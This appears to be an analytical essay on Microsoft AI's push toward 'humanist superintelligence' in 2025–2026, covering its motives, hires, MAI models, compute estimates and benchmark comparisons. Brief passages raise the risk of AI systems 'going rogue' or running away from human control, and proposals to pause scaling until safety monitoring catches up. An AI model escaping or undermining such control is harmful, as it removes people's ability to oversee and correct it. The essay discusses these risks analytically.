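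Microsoft's wish for independence from OpenAI explains more, and it predates the off-frontier strategy. In March 2025, a month before Suleyman's CNBC interview, Fortune's *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (2025) reported that Microsoft had also tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI for use in Copilot. By November, Suleyman was saying in a Business Insider interview, quoted by Windows Central, that self-sufficiency required Microsoft to train "frontier models of all scales".

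However, Suleyman had also wanted self-sufficiency in April 2025, when he thought models three to six months behind the frontier would be enough. Microsoft could also depend less on OpenAI by buying more from Anthropic. Perhaps the cap in the old OpenAI contract limited Microsoft to models behind the frontier, and he raised his aim once it was lifted. That fits his complaint about the cap, but it fits less well with April 2026, when the cap was gone and he still praised the advantages of being just behind.

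Competition for researchers helps to explain the name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 about aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence, and in June Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reuters reported that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Suleyman declined to tell Reuters whether Microsoft would match them, but said it would keep hiring from other top labs. He told Axios that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". His essay puts recruitment first in a list of obstacles and ends with an invitation to apply for jobs.

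A company that advertises itself as a "very tight second" will struggle to hire such researchers, so the new goal was useful for recruiting whether or not Microsoft ever reached it. However, recruitment does not explain why Suleyman put so many limits on the goal, since some of the researchers he wanted might well have preferred a lab that promised to pursue superintelligence without such limits.

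Those limits make more sense if Suleyman was sincere about safety. Albergotti thought he was, since Suleyman had been talking about such risks long before ChatGPT. In August 2025, before the contract changed, Suleyman had also published an essay warning against AI that seems conscious. But his worries were much the same in April as in November, so they can't explain why the strategy changed in between. A cautious company could also have stayed behind the frontier and built its medical tools on other labs' models. In his essay on superintelligence, Suleyman argues for building one kind instead of another, but gives little reason why Microsoft in particular has to build it.

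On this evidence, independence was probably the main motive, and the contract determined when Suleyman could pursue it openly. Recruitment and safety explain much of how he described the project but less of the decision to start it.

### Reactions in November 2025

Windows Central called the announcement "a surprising change of pace" from the April interview, though it was less surprising to those who had followed Suleyman's remarks in August and September.

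Goldman and Kahn saw Microsoft as the latest company to rebrand its advanced AI work, and called superintelligence "better marketing than science" for now. No such system existed, and scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. Reuters noted doubts about whether any of the new superintelligence projects could succeed without further breakthroughs. These doubts are good reasons to distrust the label, but they don't show that the work lacked substance. Microsoft could fail to build superintelligence and still build a frontier model, which would be a large change from April.

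Axios read the move as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in a crowded and expensive race. It added that Microsoft was stressing safety just as regulators were moving away from it, and that an approach with more safeguards could cost more or be less efficient than its rivals'. That is a serious worry for a company that already expected to need a year or two to reach the frontier.

Albergotti was more optimistic about the business case. Companies hesitate to give AI important work because it is unpredictable, and they spend heavily on customising it, building guardrails and having people check the results. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and wants Office and Windows to automate complex tasks without that effort. He thought its customers would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability", so the control that Suleyman wanted for safety was also something Microsoft could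 sell. But he also thought the unpredictability of today's best models was part of what makes them powerful. And if customers want average intelligence, it is not clear why Microsoft needs frontier models.

The word "superintelligence" was also contentious. Albergotti noted that a month earlier, hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a ban on superintelligence. Suleyman shared their fear of losing control, but he wanted to build a restricted version.

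The user who shared *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, expected accusations of "safety washing" but thought the essay was "an honest attempt to grapple with the future". The replies were less favorable. One commenter wrote that Microsoft "has no idea" how to stop such an AI from going rogue. Suleyman had said something similar about the whole field.

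Commenters also objected to the goal itself. If advanced AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, then building a "subordinate, controllable" companion that is much smarter than its owner and has no aims apart from the owner's might wrong the AI. One commenter feared that Suleyman would end up denying any ethical concern about the treatment of digital minds, and compared the possible result to factory farming. Better containment would not address this objection and might make the problem worse.

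## December 2025 to December 2026: what Microsoft built and how it compared with the leaders

In December 2025 Suleyman promised to stop work on any system that might "run away from us", but Microsoft did not yet have a model capable enough for that promise to matter. Over the next year the company gave him more researchers and reduced his other duties.

### New staff and a looser contract

In March 2026 Microsoft put its consumer and business versions of Copilot under one new team, and Suleyman gave up Copilot to build models full-time with the Superintelligence team. Microsoft had hired him two years earlier mainly to turn OpenAI's models into products.

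A week later, Microsoft hired a group from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, GeekWire reported. The group included Ali Farhadi, who had run Ai2; Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led its open language model OLMo; Ranjay Krishna, who led its work on multimodal models; and Sophie Lebrecht, its former chief operating officer. Ai2 was known for training good models efficiently, a useful skill for a company trying to catch up. The chair of Ai2's board said that Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier of AI, and that the board had to ask whether keeping pace there was a good use of a charity's money.

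In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract again, ending Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and removing the AGI clause. OpenAI could no longer weaken Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI, but it could now let Microsoft's rivals sell the same models. Microsoft's access became more secure but less valuable, which gave the company another reason to want good models that nobody else had.

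### Suleyman's case for second place, again

The same month, Suleyman said there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". This was an odd claim from someone who had announced a frontier lab five months earlier and whose target for reaching the frontier was 2027. He told Albergotti his reason was that Microsoft could use "all the preview versions of the best models in the world" in its products and in developing its own models.

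This argument differs from the one he made in April 2025, that waiting three to six months made a model cheaper to build. Microsoft gets early access through its contracts with other labs and would presumably keep it if its own models caught up, so early access explains why being behind did Microsoft little harm but doesn't give it a reason to stay behind.

It is also unclear how much the previews could help Suleyman's researchers, because he refused to let them distil other labs' models. They could still use the previews to write code or to see which abilities were possible.

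Albergotti heard "a generous serving of cope" in the remark and thought Suleyman surely wanted to lead. But he also thought staying right behind the leaders "could be a smart play". Chips, memory and energy were scarce. Token prices were falling, but developers were using so many more tokens that their total bills were rising. In those conditions, there was a market for slightly worse but much more efficient models.

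### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI announced seven models on 2 June 2026, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. The Stack pointed out that five of the seven were updates of existing Microsoft models, but read the launch as a declaration that the company would not replace its dependence on OpenAI with a similar dependence on Anthropic. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) called MAI-Thinking-1 "a real milestone for its dependency hedge".

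MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture of experts with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb that training compute is six times active parameters times tokens, this took:

6 × 35 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is small for a leading lab. Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Microsoft therefore used less than a third as much compute as OpenAI had three years earlier, and about an eightieth as much as xAI. (Counting the later stages of Microsoft's training would narrow these gaps somewhat.)

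The figure also casts doubt on how much the old contract had held Microsoft back. The 15,000 H100 chips used for MAI-1-preview could have done 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. If Microsoft trained that model for at least two weeks while the old compute cap was in force, the cap would also have allowed MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training.

Microsoft AI made its work harder by refusing several shortcuts. It avoided distillation because, according to its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), a model that imitates another is tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations. The team also used no text generated by language models in pre-training, tried to remove such text from what it collected, and used no open-source training datasets, according to the technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026).

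After pre-training, the team relied on what it calls a "hill-climbing machine", which puts the model in simulated tasks that have a score. In a coding task, for example, the model reads and edits files, and a suite of tests grades the result. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. Suleyman told Semafor that the next step was to do the same for messy office work, which has no obvious right answer and must first be turned "into something that has a score". Microsoft also offers to tune models this way for particular jobs. Microsoft said a version tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with up to ten times the efficiency, according to The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*.

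MAI-Thinking-1 performed well for a medium-sized model. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. But Pritchard (2026) reported in *Microsoft MAI vs Claude* that Opus 4.6 was ahead on three other tests, covering PhD-level science, command-line work and an older set of software problems.

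Microsoft AI also had professional raters blindly compare the model's answers on 1,276 tasks with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model. Microsoft AI wrote that the raters preferred its model but didn't give the margin. Another Microsoft page says they rated the two "at parity". That page also gives a lower AIME 2025 score, 95.9%, so it may describe another version of the model. Either way, the difference in ratings was probably small.

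### MAI-Base-2

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft AI announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. It is a base model, so it has not yet had post-training.

The same day, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's recent models, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the compute. He based the comparison on confidential information about OpenAI's models, according to a Business Insider report retold in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Ehsan (2026) noted in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that investors barely reacted.

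The size of the run allows a rough check. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and 38 days is about 3.3 million seconds. If the run achieved 40% of the maximum, it used:

16,000 × 0.4 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

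If Suleyman was right about the quarter, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about eight times the pre-training compute of MAI-Thinking-1. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

A fourfold saving is about what a follower should expect, since it matches Scher's median estimate for a six-month lag. That gap is plausible because OpenAI must have finished its base model some time before releasing GPT-5.6 in the summer. Microsoft deserves some credit for doing this without distillation, though it also had contractual access to OpenAI's research.

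Suleyman made an even bolder comparison with DeepSeek, saying that Microsoft's model needed a twelfth as much compute as DeepSeek's. If he meant total compute, DeepSeek would have used about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than xAI used for Grok 4. He more likely meant the compute needed to reach the same quality.

In November he gave a public figure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed that labs compare their base models by log-perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure comes from showing a model some text it has not seen and recording the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

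log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p* over all the tokens)

The same day, with OpenAI's permission, Suleyman reported that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, where a lower score is better (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). Since e^(−0.819) ≈ 0.44, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 44%.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
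|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-1 Base, Microsoft's earlier model | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's best internal model | about 0.76 | 47% |

On these figures, MAI-Base-2 closed about three-fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's best model. In October, Suleyman had said it was better than the base of GPT-5.6 Sol, but this time he said only that it was "in the same ballpark". He may have been using different tests, but he would probably have mentioned it if Microsoft had won on OpenAI's tests.

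Log-perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that it measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it misses "at least half the picture". In the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure, while its finished models improved enormously. Microsoft could therefore match OpenAI's base model and still be well behind in the training that follows.

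### The models of November 2026

Microsoft AI released seven more models on 17 November, at Microsoft's Ignite conference, and sold them mainly on price. In Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), the division still promises to keep customers "at the frontier of capability", but the comparisons are about cost:

| Model | Rival | Performance against the rival | Price or cost against the rival |
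|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | about 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | better, on one security test | under 2% |

The 5% comparison with Opus 5.5 made headlines, but the 40% comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is more informative. If both percentages use the same measure of price, Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers could get most of the saving by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. In *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, Aleinikov (2026) also questioned what the 5% figure leaves out, and pointed to a sharp drop in MAI Code 2's performance on another coding test, SWE-Atlas.

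*At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft as betting that software teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than the best model for every job. Microsoft also offers routing, in which software chooses a model for each job, so customers can keep using other labs' models for the hardest work. This approach is close to what Suleyman proposed in April 2025.

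Selling "good enough" models is difficult because the leaders sell them too. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. It came out less than four weeks after Astra. A company that takes months to follow the leaders has to offer a model much cheaper than Sol to compete.

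Decision-1.1, which Microsoft showed at the conference, automates decisions in business software and is built on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 rather than developed from scratch, according to 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026).

### The lag in months

The simplest measure of Microsoft's lag is the number of months since the release of the rival that each of its models matched. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release of GPT-5.6 to 9 July, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* first lists GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

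| Microsoft model | Date | What it matched | Rival's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2 June | Opus 4.6, on SWE-Bench Pro | 5 February | 3.8 months |
| MAI-Base-2 | 15 October | GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, at predicting text | 9 July | 3.2 months |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | 17 November | GPT-6 Astra, on one security test | 3 September | 2.5 months |
| MAI Code 2 | 17 November | GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly, at coding | 29 September | 1.6 months |

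By this count, Microsoft was about three months behind the leaders in June, the short end of Suleyman's three-to-six-month range, and less than three months behind in November. Suleyman described the June position similarly, telling Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with the state of the art of "just a few months ago".

But the true lag was longer. MAI-Thinking-1 reached public preview only by 12 August, six months after Opus 4.6 was released. The comparison for MAI-Base-2 used the release date of a finished model, but MAI-Base-2 was itself unfinished, and in mid-November Microsoft AI's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model. The two November models are specialists, which can match a general model at one job while being far worse at most others.

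Scores on a broad index would settle the matter, but none seem to have been published for any of these four models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index on 27 October, it named six leading models. Five came from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Opus 5.5 first at 58 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth at 50. This shows only that Microsoft had no general model in the top six, so its overall lag could be well over six months.

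### Doubts about catching up

By June, critics were saying that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were too far ahead for Microsoft to catch. Suleyman replied in the Semafor interview that Microsoft was one of the world's largest technology companies and had "the resources to make sure that we do catch up". He added that the leaders had changed before (OpenAI only gained traction around 2017, in his view) and that less than 1% of the potential market was using coding and reasoning models.

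Microsoft had the money, but it had not yet used the largest clusters to train its models. The 16,000 chips that trained MAI-Base-2 have about as much computing power as 40,000 H100s, less than three times that of the cluster that trained MAI-1-preview. Suleyman had hinted at an increase of six to ten times. Perhaps Microsoft was using more chips for other training or saving them for its next model. If it was doing neither, its resources were going to something other than model training.

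Semafor also questioned whether good models would help much if people didn't use them. Microsoft had told employees in some divisions that it would cut off their access to Anthropic's Claude Code, so that they would use and improve Microsoft's own coding tool. Some employees resented the decision and suspected cost-cutting. Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% that year, partly because investors were disappointed by how few people used Copilot.

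### The aim in late 2026

Suleyman still spoke of scale and superintelligence. In the keynote published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), he said that "intelligence is now a function of compute" and that labs would apply a thousand times more compute to frontier models in the next few years. According to The Executive Brief's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*, he also called superintelligence "just around the corner".

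Farhadi sounded quite different. Five months after he joined, GeekWire described him as head of the Superintelligence team. When it asked him about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He expected labs to compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment rather than on larger models with better benchmark scores. If a narrow model can match a big one at a fraction of the cost, he said, "it's just a no-brainer". His team was building general models as well as specialised ones, including a medical model with the Mayo Clinic.

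The two men may disagree less than it seems. Suleyman had always described humanist superintelligence as mostly domain-specific, and the Mayo Clinic model fits that description well. But a cheap coding model is an ordinary commercial product that a lab could sell without pursuing superintelligence.

In September, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). When it announced MAI-Thinking-1, it had already said that models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control" and must not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety. In training, the team penalised both needless refusals and unsafe answers.

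Suleyman's most concrete step on the larger danger of AI becoming too capable to control was his reply to Pachocki in November. Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits to log-perplexity that they would not cross until safety monitoring caught up. Suleyman said Microsoft "fully" supported OpenAI's transparency and would keep reporting its progress on a shared test. In the post that Faisal quotes, he did not accept or propose a limit. Pachocki's measure could supply part of what Suleyman's promise of December 2025 lacked, a number at which Microsoft would stop.
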